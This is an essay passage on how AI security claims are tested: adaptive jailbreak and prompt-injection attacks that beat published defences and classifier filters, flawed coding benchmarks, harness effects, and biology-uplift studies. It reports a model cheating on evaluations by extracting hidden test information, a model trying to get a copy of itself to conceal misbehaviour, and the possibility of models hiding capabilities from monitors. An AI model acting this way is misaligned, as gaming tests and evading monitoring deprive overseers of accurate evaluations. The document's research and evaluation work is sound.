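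Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine defences from a single conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradient, for example by adding a random or jagged step to the calculation. This makes attacks that follow the gradient fail, but the adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues replaced these steps with smooth approximations when calculating the gradient, and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, in which developers train the network on adversarial examples. In the better-known version, developers generate new examples throughout training. Under attack, that network still classified 47% of the images correctly, and the attacks did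 not disprove the claims made for it.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no new defences came with adaptive tests in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and defeated every one using only well-known techniques. Many of the researchers who proposed these defences had reused an adaptive attack from earlier work without reworking it for their own defence. One of the thirteen was built to hide the gradient, two years after Athalye and colleagues explained why that fails. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

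### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did the same for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The defences' developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

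Two of the defences only change the prompt, either by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. The standard attacks in a public test set beat them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack beat them more than 95% of the time. For a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of four filters, separate programs that try to spot malicious text, let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

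Most of the automated attacks used one language model against another. The attacking model proposes text, receives the defended system's response and a score, and tries again. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked a range of models and defences. The contestants didn't know which defence they faced, if any, and together they beat every challenge. On a subset of the challenges, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans 100%. The humans' figure counts a success if any contestant got through, so it doesn't show that a typical person is better than the program, but a system on the open internet also faces many attackers.

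Nasr and colleagues chose the 12 defences to cover a range of techniques, so we can't infer from the results what fraction of all defences would fail. They also gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, against filters, let the search program see the filter's confidence score, which a real outsider might not have. They say they weren't trying to measure how hard each defence is to break. A defence that failed here could still make attacks harder, and they think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

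### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a defence

Designers who test a defence on a public list of attacks have usually seen those attacks, and may have trained the defence on them or on similar ones. In real use, an attacker can study the defence before writing an attack. A low attack success rate on the list may therefore only mean that the defence stops attacks like those on the list. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with reported attack success rates near zero on public test sets were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

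The lists also become outdated. People collected these prompts because they worked on some earlier model, and a prompt that no longer works on anything will fail against a weak defence as well as a strong one. In Kaur's terms, the two success rates are then almost equal, so the failure is hardly evidence that the defence is strong. Adding more prompts of the same kind would measure their success rate more precisely but would not show how strong the defence is.

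Some designers try to solve this by keeping part of the defence secret. MELON, one of the 12, runs the model a second time on a decoy task and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions as before. This should work as long as the attacker doesn't know about the decoy. An automated search that had no information about the defence still got through 76% of the time, and one that had the full design got through 95% of the time. (The title of the MELON paper calls it a "provable defense".)

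Combining several weak defences doesn't reliably help either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reported that, for image classifiers, a group of detectors was not significantly harder to beat than its individual detectors. Nasr and colleagues also got past several language-model filters running together.

### The working exploit

A working attack tends to quickly settle arguments about whether a defence is broken. Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the teams that developed all thirteen defences before publishing. Twelve teams accepted that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

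People in computer security have a slogan, "POC || GTFO", which roughly means "show a proof of concept or get out". A proof of concept is a working attack. *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends the custom. ("Wordcelism" is slang for relying too much on verbal argument.) The essay argues that it's easy to invent an attack that sounds convincing to an ordinary engineer, and that most such attacks fail on a detail the defenders had thought of. It adds that people lose little by giving warnings that turn out to be wrong, because others remember the ones that came true and forget the rest.

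The essay imagines a critic in the 1980s telling the programmer of a small network service that careless memory handling might let outsiders run their own code. In one version, they discuss it and agree on a fix for an attack that wouldn't have worked, which leaves the real vulnerability open. In the other, the programmer demands a working attack. The critic spends eight weeks building one and finds that the original idea was wrong and the real problem was worse. They fix that problem, and years later somebody finds a way around the fix.

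So the custom filters out imaginary attacks but, as Herley's argument implies, can't certify that a system is secure. A reader of the essay suggested a softer rule for dangers that nobody can demonstrate yet, under which people either produce a proof of concept or admit they are unsure.

The essay also treats both of the imagined fixes as second best to changing the programming language so that the mistake is impossible. To see that option, the programmer would have to understand why the whole class of attacks works, which a single exploit doesn't necessarily reveal. Engineers have that understanding of memory errors, but nobody knows what the equivalent change to the inside of a language model would be.

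### Paying people to break a defence

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best case for relying on experiment, because Anthropic paid a lot of people to attack them and published what happened. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the model's reply as it appears and can cut it off partway. Both are language models trained on examples that another model generated from written rules (the "constitution") about what is and isn't allowed.

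The target was universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues reason that a novice trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell whether the answers were right, so an occasional leak would be much less useful than a method that works every time.

About 183 people actively took part in the first programme, which offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that worked on ten questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and sent in 113 reports. None of the reports got all ten answers at even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, though nine got more than six. Many of the best scores came from fooling the automated grader, for instance with very long answers, rather than beating the filters. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic,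 so it was far too strict to release.

The team then built a version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than an unprotected model, and tested it on automatically generated attacks. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected version of Claude for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page on the project, reports that 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

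Anthropic points out that the contest was easier than a real attack because participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and the company didn't repair the filters while the contest was running. Both points are fair, but the contest lasted only a week, and real attackers have no such limit.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that continued attacks on the two-filter design exposed a weakness. The second filter saw the reply without the question, so it could miss a reply written in a code that the user had set up beforehand. The team replaced the pair with one filter that reads the question and the reply together. To save money, they then put a cheaper filter in front to decide which conversations needed a closer look. In the final version, a probe on the model's internal activity does this screening. It passes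 about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter, and the whole system refuses only 0.05% of traffic.

| System | Attempts | Attacks that answered at least six of eight questions | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads question and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | none at full detail, but outside experts later found universal jailbreaks |
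| Probe, then a larger filter | 198,000 | 1 | none |

An answer counts in this table if it has at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, except where the table says "full detail". The last system had the lowest rate of serious attacks, after attackers spent about 1,736 hours on it, but it also had the fewest attempts, at 198,000. If it were no better than the first system, that many attempts would produce between three and four serious attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. There would also be about a one in three chance that no attack answered all eight questions. The new design is probably better, because it removes a weakness that the team understood, but these counts alone are weak evidence of that.

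The paid participants failed to find a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside the programme then found some, with a lot of effort and the help of automated tools. This finding appears in a footnote, but it matters because it shows that the participants' failure did not mean the system had no universal jailbreak, only that the people who had attacked it so far had not found one.

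### How Anthropic worded the claim

Sharma and colleagues carefully wrote in their summary that in more than 3,000 estimated hours, no participant found a universal jailbreak that got information from an early version of the system in similar detail to an unprotected model, across most of the questions. They stated the effort, the version and the standard of success, and did not claim that the next attacker would fail. Their summary is close to the record of attacks survived that Böhme recommends.

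The standard of success is open to dispute, however. While the public contest was running, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he was disappointed with the goal of a single universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues' answer is reasonable for a novice who needs help with every step, but less convincing for someone with training who is stuck on one.

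The definition of a universal jailbreak also changed slightly, from one that works on the "vast majority" of questions in a field in the first paper to one that works on "a majority" in the second. The one serious attack on the final system got answers to at least six of eight questions, so it was arguably universal by the second definition. Cunningham and colleagues say that nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight, which is accurate but easy to misread as saying that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

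### Correction after the fact

LeCun could reasonably cite this history in support of his view. Experimenters showed which claims were false and improved their methods without needing a theory of how networks compute. Cunningham and colleagues could fix the filter that read only replies because they could see what information it was missing.

Athalye and colleagues had something like a theory, though it was about the attacks more than the networks. They explained why a gradient-following attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist, and derived from this some warning signs that anyone could check for in a new defence. For example, an attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, so if the attack still fails, the attack is faulty. Their explanation also implied that later defences would break if they only hid the gradient.

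But users who trusted a paper's claims were unprotected until someone corrected those claims. Researchers still had no general way to tell which new defence would hold. Nor did they apply the earlier lessons to language models. Nasr and colleagues think that adaptive testing of language-model defences in 2025 was worse than that of image classifiers ten years earlier. Even adversarial training, the main defence to survive attack, protects mostly against the kinds of input change that developers used in training.

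Experiments have been very effective at refuting security claims. They can also support a narrower claim about how much work an attack takes. The serious attack on Anthropic's final system took 30 hours to find, and the one universal jailbreak against the single filter took 100 hours. A developer could use such figures to estimate how much skilled work a break requires, and a threat model is supposed to state the attacker's resources anyway. The estimate would need regular updating, since a better tool or a published trick could suddenly reduce it.

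### Simpler targets

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that tests of language-model defences combine too many parts. A typical test needs a varied set of harmful requests, an attack and a second language model to judge whether the answers are harmful. If the result changes, it's hard to know which part was responsible. To make experiments more trustworthy, they suggest studying narrow problems where success is easy to recognise, such as whether an attacker can make a model use slurs.

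Their more interesting proposal is to train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a certain hidden input. Researchers would then know in advance that some input releases the key. An attack that can't find one is too weak, so its failure against other models is little evidence that they are secure. This test would help to replace a check that worked for image classifiers, which was to remove all limits on the attack and confirm that it succeeds. An unlimited attack can always fool an image classifier by swapping the picture for another one, but automated attacks on language models often fail even when they can write anything.

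Outsiders had broken large numbers of image-classifier defences, but Schwinn and colleagues also predicted that they would probably not do the same to language-model defences, because the attacks take too much time and computing. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 language-model defences. Their team had members at three of the richest AI companies, though, so university groups may still lack the time and computing for such attacks.

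Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a simple test may have little to do with real attacks. Image classifiers that resisted tiny changes to pixels sometimes failed when somebody changed the colours. Simple rewordings of harmful requests have got past most leading language models. People working on the messy real problem found these rewordings after automated attacks had missed them.

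## How tests overstate and understate what models can do

These attacks matter little against a model that lacks dangerous capabilities. If a model doesn't know how to make a nerve agent, a jailbreak that gets it to try will only produce nonsense. A developer can therefore sometimes argue that a model couldn't do the harm even if its refusals failed. That argument depends on a capability claim, which is a statement about what a model can or cannot do when properly prompted and equipped. Developers usually support such claims with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In 2025 and 2026, people who checked some of the best-known benchmarks found that the scores could be far too high or far too low.

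### Leaked answers and faulty marking

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each based on a bug report or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a change that passes all of a set of hidden tests. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having engineers remove bad problems from an older one, and scores on it became standard in announcements of new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

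After the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found that 59.4% of these problems had faults in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In one case the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentions, so a programmer who fixed the bug correctly but chose another name would fail.

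That comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. If nobody could pass those honestly, the highest honest score would be around 84%, and the leading models were already close to that. The number of faulty problems could well be higher, because OpenAI only looked at problems that its model often failed. This is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it misses tests so lax that wrong fixes pass, because those problems look solved.

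The other fault was leakage. The 12 projects are public, so their fixes are in the kind of text that companies train on. OpenAI noticed this when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. One required a setting, "edit_only", that the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software in which this setting had appeared. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for 15 turns per problem, with GPT-5 adapting its approach as it went. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some tasks.

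Leaks raise a model's score and unfair tests lower it, but we can't assume that the two effects cancel out. A model that has read the original fix also knows which function name an unfair test requires, so a leak helps more when the tests are unfair. Two models that program equally well could then get different scores because one had seen more of the answers.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and software engineers found 249 in a separate review.

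In the eight months before this audit, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. At 80.3%, the best model passed 587 of the 731 tasks, but only 531 are sound by the lower count of faults. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers were right. Lax tests explain some of these passes, but they were the main fault in only about 30 tasks by the first review and 69 by the second. For the rest, the model presumably guessed what an unclear task required or found the answer elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

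### When a model cheats

If a model copies the answer, the tester has to decide how to score it. This became a serious problem in June 2026, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reports that it detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

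| How METR scored the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in all three cases. METR doesn't consider any of the estimates a robust measurement.

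A company that wants to use the model as a programmer would probably count cheating as failure, because it didn't get the work it asked for. But the model might have been able to do the task without cheating, and the usual rule assumes it couldn't. Excluding the attempts where it cheated avoids that assumption, but this removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide.

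For security, there is a case for counting some of the cheating as a different kind of success. A model that finds a hole in its test environment and writes code to exploit it has shown, on a small scale, the skill that people test for when they assess dangerous hacking ability. Under the usual rule, that skill lowers its score. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced different scores.

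### The same model with different equipment

A model takes a test through software called a harness, which presents the task, carries out the model's actions and controls what it remembers. In September 2026, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, received two very different scores on the same day because it was tested with two different harnesses. The benchmark was ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter.

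The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of letting them overflow. The two headline scores used different settings for how long the model should think, but this explains little of the gap. With both at the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Even with the setting at "none", it scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, far above its best result with the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $17,000 against $26,000 for the runs at the maximum setting.

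ARC Prize has sensible reasons to publish both scores. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, which makes it good for comparing models, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. But only the higher score is relevant to a claim about what Astra *cannot* do, since an attacker wouldn't choose the worse and more expensive setup. Mixing the two scores can also mislead readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

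OpenAI had found the cause of the difference two months earlier, while looking into Sol's poor result. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the 7.8% was puzzling because Sol had finished much longer games, such as Pokémon FireRed. Two OpenAI employees read some of its attempts and saw that it was working out each game from scratch at every move. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after each action, and it dropped the oldest moves once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. The employees switched on the two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed the same kind of gap.

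### Measuring the wrong thing

Even an honest, well-equipped model with a fair marker can get a misleading score if the test doesn't measure the quality it is named after. How well a test measures that quality is called its construct validity, a term from psychology, where researchers can't measure traits like personality directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, with "harmlessness" as a typical example. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended quality, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-life tasks.

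One of Bean and colleagues' examples is the AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its numbers are manageable by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it will handle larger numbers, which are hard for language models. Another is GSM8K, a set of word problems in primary-school arithmetic that its makers describe as useful for probing "informal reasoning". A model might fail a question because it misread the story or made an arithmetic mistake. It might also succeed because it had already seen the question, and scores drop significantly on newly written questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues still judge GSM8K to be a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they are more critical of citing it as a test of logical reasoning.

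These percentages describe what researchers wrote in their papers, and a test may be good even if its paper doesn't discuss validity. The reviewers also agreed only moderately. The review therefore shows that many benchmark makers hadn't established that their tests were valid, but it doesn't show how many of the tests are misleading.

### Answering questions and working in a laboratory

The most serious doubts about construct validity concern biological weapons, because developers mostly test for this danger with written questions, while making a weapon takes hands-on work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems that come up in laboratory work. In the paper's own study, 57 people who weren't biologists attempted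 similar questions and computer-based tasks, some with language models and others with only the ordinary internet. Accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them, roughly a fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The models often scored even higher on their own.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this kind of advantage carries over to a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant experience spent eight weeks trying to complete laboratory tasks, with no instructor and no written method. A random half could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, as well as the internet. The main outcome was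 finishing three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models finished all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The trial is too weak to show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but hardly anyone finished in either group. With so few successes, they calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing. They would therefore find "no significant difference" 64% of the time if the models doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if the models did nothing. In Kaur's terms, that is a likelihood ratio of about two-thirds, enough to move someone from 50% to 40% confidence that the models doubled the odds.

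Other parts of the data point to some benefit. People with models were more likely to succeed at growing cells (69% against 55%), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, people with models were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models probably did help, but modestly, and much less than the question-based results might have suggested.

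Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The first is that experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. Both groups also found YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it. If so, written tests overstate the danger from novices. The second is that the participants may have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded a picture, and four hours of training may not have been enough. In that case, the trial understates what a more skilled user could get. Hong and colleagues can't separate the two explanations, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case. The models in the trial are also more than a year old now.

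The two studies aren't a clean comparison either, since some of Zhang and colleagues' participants already had experience in testing models and writing prompts.

### Puzzles with no solution

Tests can also make models look worse than they are. The best-known argument about this began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that get harder in regular steps. Reasoning models write out long private working before they answer. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Past a certain number of disks, the models' accuracy collapsed. They also began to write less working as the puzzles got too hard for them. *The Illusion of Thinking* interpreted these results as a basic limit in the models' ability to carry out logical steps.

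Another puzzle asks the model to get pairs of people across a river by boat, with rules about who can be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) criticises the original experiment for including versions that are mathematically impossible. A boat that holds three people can't get more than five pairs across, so the models scored zero on larger versions that had no solution. The original researchers have since limited the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They reply that their main finding still holds, because the models were already failing at small sizes.

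*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the models had to write out every move. A Tower of Hanoi with *N* disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 32,767 for 15 disks. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, several leading models gave correct answers nearly every time. The *Comment* calls this test preliminary. It is also fairly easy, since the program is a standard exercise in programming courses and the models may have remembered it. *The Illusion of Thinking* has a reasonable answer to the objection. When the models were given the procedure and only had to follow it, their accuracy collapsed at about the same point as before. The same thing happened with a less familiar puzzle about jumping checkers.

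Much of this disagreement goes away if we state the capability claims separately. There is decent evidence that these models couldn't reliably carry out thousands of steps in writing. But that doesn't show they couldn't solve the 15-disk puzzle, because anybody with a laptop could run the program. A security claim therefore has to cover what the model can do when a laptop is available.

### How common these errors are in security research

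*Chasing Shadows*, a paper by Evertz, Risse and colleagues for the 2026 NDSS security conference, lists nine pitfalls in research on language models and security, including leaked test data, unchecked marking by other models, and inputs too long for the model to read in full. Fifteen researchers checked 72 papers from leading security and software engineering conferences, with two reviewers for each paper, and found at least one pitfall in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers considered at least likely to be present.

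The most common pitfall, which applied fully to 53 of the 72 papers, was failing to say exactly which version of a model the researchers had used. This can make a result hard to rely on, but it doesn't make the result wrong, so the finding that every paper had a pitfall is less serious than it sounds. Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret to keep and tried 1,000 attacks on each. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the secret in 4.6% of attempts, and another version with the same product name did so in 16.1%. A result reported only for "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could therefore be off by a factor of more than three for the version a reader was using.

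Their most informative experiment measured how much leaked test questions raise a model's score. They took three collections of program code with known security flaws and trained a small model to tell flawed functions from sound ones, keeping 20% of each collection back as a test. Then they trained five more models on each collection, mixing in an increasing share of the test questions. They scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that are correct. The score rose in nearly a straight line with the amount of leakage, and leaking a fifth of the test added between 0.08 and 0.11. Overstating the score of a tool meant to find security flaws is dangerous because its users would trust it to catch flaws that it misses.

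Evertz and colleagues next checked whether seven well-known models had already memorised one of the collections. They gave each model the first half of 100 programmers' notes about changes to the code, and the first half of 100 functions, and asked for the rest. No model completed any of them, even approximately. They call this surprising and encouraging, and they think leakage is unlikely in this case. They also searched a set of public web archives that OpenAI had listed as a source for GPT-3 and didn't find the projects there.

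But these requests were fixed, while OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified used a questioner that adapted to each reply, and the audit found memorised material in every model it tested. The data and models were different, so both results may be correct. Still, a fixed probe that finds nothing is weak evidence, as is a fixed list of attacks that all fail, because an adaptive attempt might succeed. An adaptive questioner that has the answers might reveal them, so OpenAI had a second model check for that.

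### Does catching these errors take a theory?

People found all these errors by experiment or careful checking, which supports those who think good experiments are enough. But each time, someone first had to suspect that something was wrong, so it also matters where the suspicions came from.

Finding these problems didn't require a theory of neural networks. The engineers who found the unfair programming tests needed to know about software, and would have found the same faults in an exam for human programmers. Identifying the impossible river crossings took some mathematics. METR caught Sol's cheating by looking at what it had done, much as an invigilator would. Hong and colleagues started from the idea that people's laboratory skill is different from their book knowledge. OpenAI's employees had an advantage with ARC-AGI-3 because they knew that the company trains its models to retain their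 private reasoning between steps. They knew how the product was built, but didn't have to explain what its weights compute.

Of these errors, only leakage takes a claim about networks to diagnose, which is that they can store passages from their training text and reproduce them later. Even this is a very general observation from experiments. So these researchers guarded against error mostly through ordinary test design, plus some theory of the task in the river crossing case, and hardly at all through a theory of how networks compute.

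Experimenters can also guard against errors they haven't thought of. The laboratory trial randomly assigned who got the models, which tends to balance the two groups even on qualities that nobody measured. Similarly, someone who doubts a model's programming score can write new problems, supervise the model while it works, and have people check the results, without knowing whether leaks, lax tests or cheating inflated the score. If the ability is real, it should show up there too. Experiment therefore seems a fairly good guard against *overstating* what a model can do, as long as somebody pays for a test that is close to the real task.

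It is much worse at preventing understatement. Two settings nearly tripled Sol's score, and nobody can tell from that experiment whether a third would double it. Each result with better equipment shows only that the model can do at least that much. To show that no prompt, tool or extra training would get more out of it, researchers would need an account of what the model has and hasn't learned, which nobody has for large models.

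### Arguing that a model is unable to do harm

The security claims discussed here rest on an inability argument, the argument that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to do the harm. Developers can include this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the UK AI Security Institute's template for an inability argument about cyberattacks, the developer lists the ways a model could contribute to an attack, chooses test tasks to stand in for each of them, specifies how to run the tasks, and connects the results to the conclusion. The conclusion follows only if a model that could do the real harm would also have succeeded at the tasks.

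Errors that make a model look weaker than it is matter more for safety, because they could lead a developer to release something dangerous. These errors can come from unfair tests, a harness that deletes the model's reasoning, or a rule that scores a successful exploit as a failure. If leaked answers instead make a model look more dangerous than it is, the developer adds safeguards it didn't need, which wastes money but doesn't hurt anyone. OpenAI acknowledges in its audit of SWE-bench Pro that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

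An inability argument still depends on what an attacker could do, even though no jailbreak can extract a capability the model doesn't have. The model must lack the capability even when "properly prompted and equipped", so testers have to show that nobody within the threat model could bring it out. They therefore have to put at least as much work into elicitation (the prompting, tools and training used to bring out a model's full capability) as an attacker would. Herley's asymmetry applies here as well, since any number of failed attempts to elicit the capability may only mean that the testers weren't good enough.

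An inability argument can still be convincing when the model is far below the dangerous level. If a harm would take ten times the measured capability, a threefold measurement error wouldn't change the conclusion, but a 24-fold error, the size of the spread in METR's estimates for Sol, would. Developers who make this argument should therefore state the margin and compare it with the largest measurement errors found in similar tests.

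Despite Sol's three time horizons, METR judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It also judged that Sol was below the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The time horizon couldn't support these judgments, so METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The scores therefore came from the company whose model was being evaluated. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions. Relying on the trend means predicting something nobody had measured properly, so it counts as a modest theory by the definition used here. The trend would mislead if a capability appeared suddenly, and researchers disagree about whether apparent jumps of that kind are real.

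An inability argument also assumes that the model tried to do well on the test. METR saw Sol reason about being evaluated, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI caught and reported these incidents, because worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. But METR says it might worry more about a future model that showed less misbehaviour, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. If it had, a poor score on a test of dangerous skills could mean either that it lacked the skills or that it was hiding them. METR thinks ordinary tests before release can't show an outside evaluator whether models are learning to evade monitoring, and that the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

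In August 2026, before it released Astra, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and less than a month later it classified Astra at that level. The August statement meant only that OpenAI's evidence no longer supported the argument that Astra was unable to carry out such attacks. Any claim that Astra was safe to release therefore had to depend on who could use it and what the safeguards would stop.

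## How unexpected behaviour is found and explained

Developers can only test for behaviour that somebody has thought of. A company that checks its email assistant for leaks won't notice that the assistant has also started giving violent advice, unless someone happens to ask it the right question. Researchers have still found several things in neural networks that nobody was testing for, and have studied four of them closely enough to show what an explanation adds to the discovery.

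### Training that went on too long

Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, two researchers at OpenAI, wanted to know how many sums a small language model has to see before it can add any two numbers. At first their models memorised the examples and failed on new ones. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*, the pair then accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours, and came back to find that the models could add. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that a network's accuracy on new examples could rise from chance to perfect long after it had memorised the old ones. No theory had led them to look for this. Most researchers would have stopped training much earlier, because a network that has memorised its examples and fails on new ones appears to have stopped learning.

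Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined the inner workings of one such network. It added numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 makes 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right, but it did badly on the others until it had gone through the training sums about 10,000 times. Then its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%.

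The network had learned a method that nobody had programmed. It converts each number *a* into an angle, which is *a*/113 of a full turn multiplied by some whole number *k*. It then uses standard trigonometric identities to combine the angles for *a* and *b* into the angle for *a* + *b*. An angle starts again from zero after a full turn, just as the sum must start again from zero at 113. To score a possible answer *c*, the network subtracts the angle for *c* and takes the cosine of the result, which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

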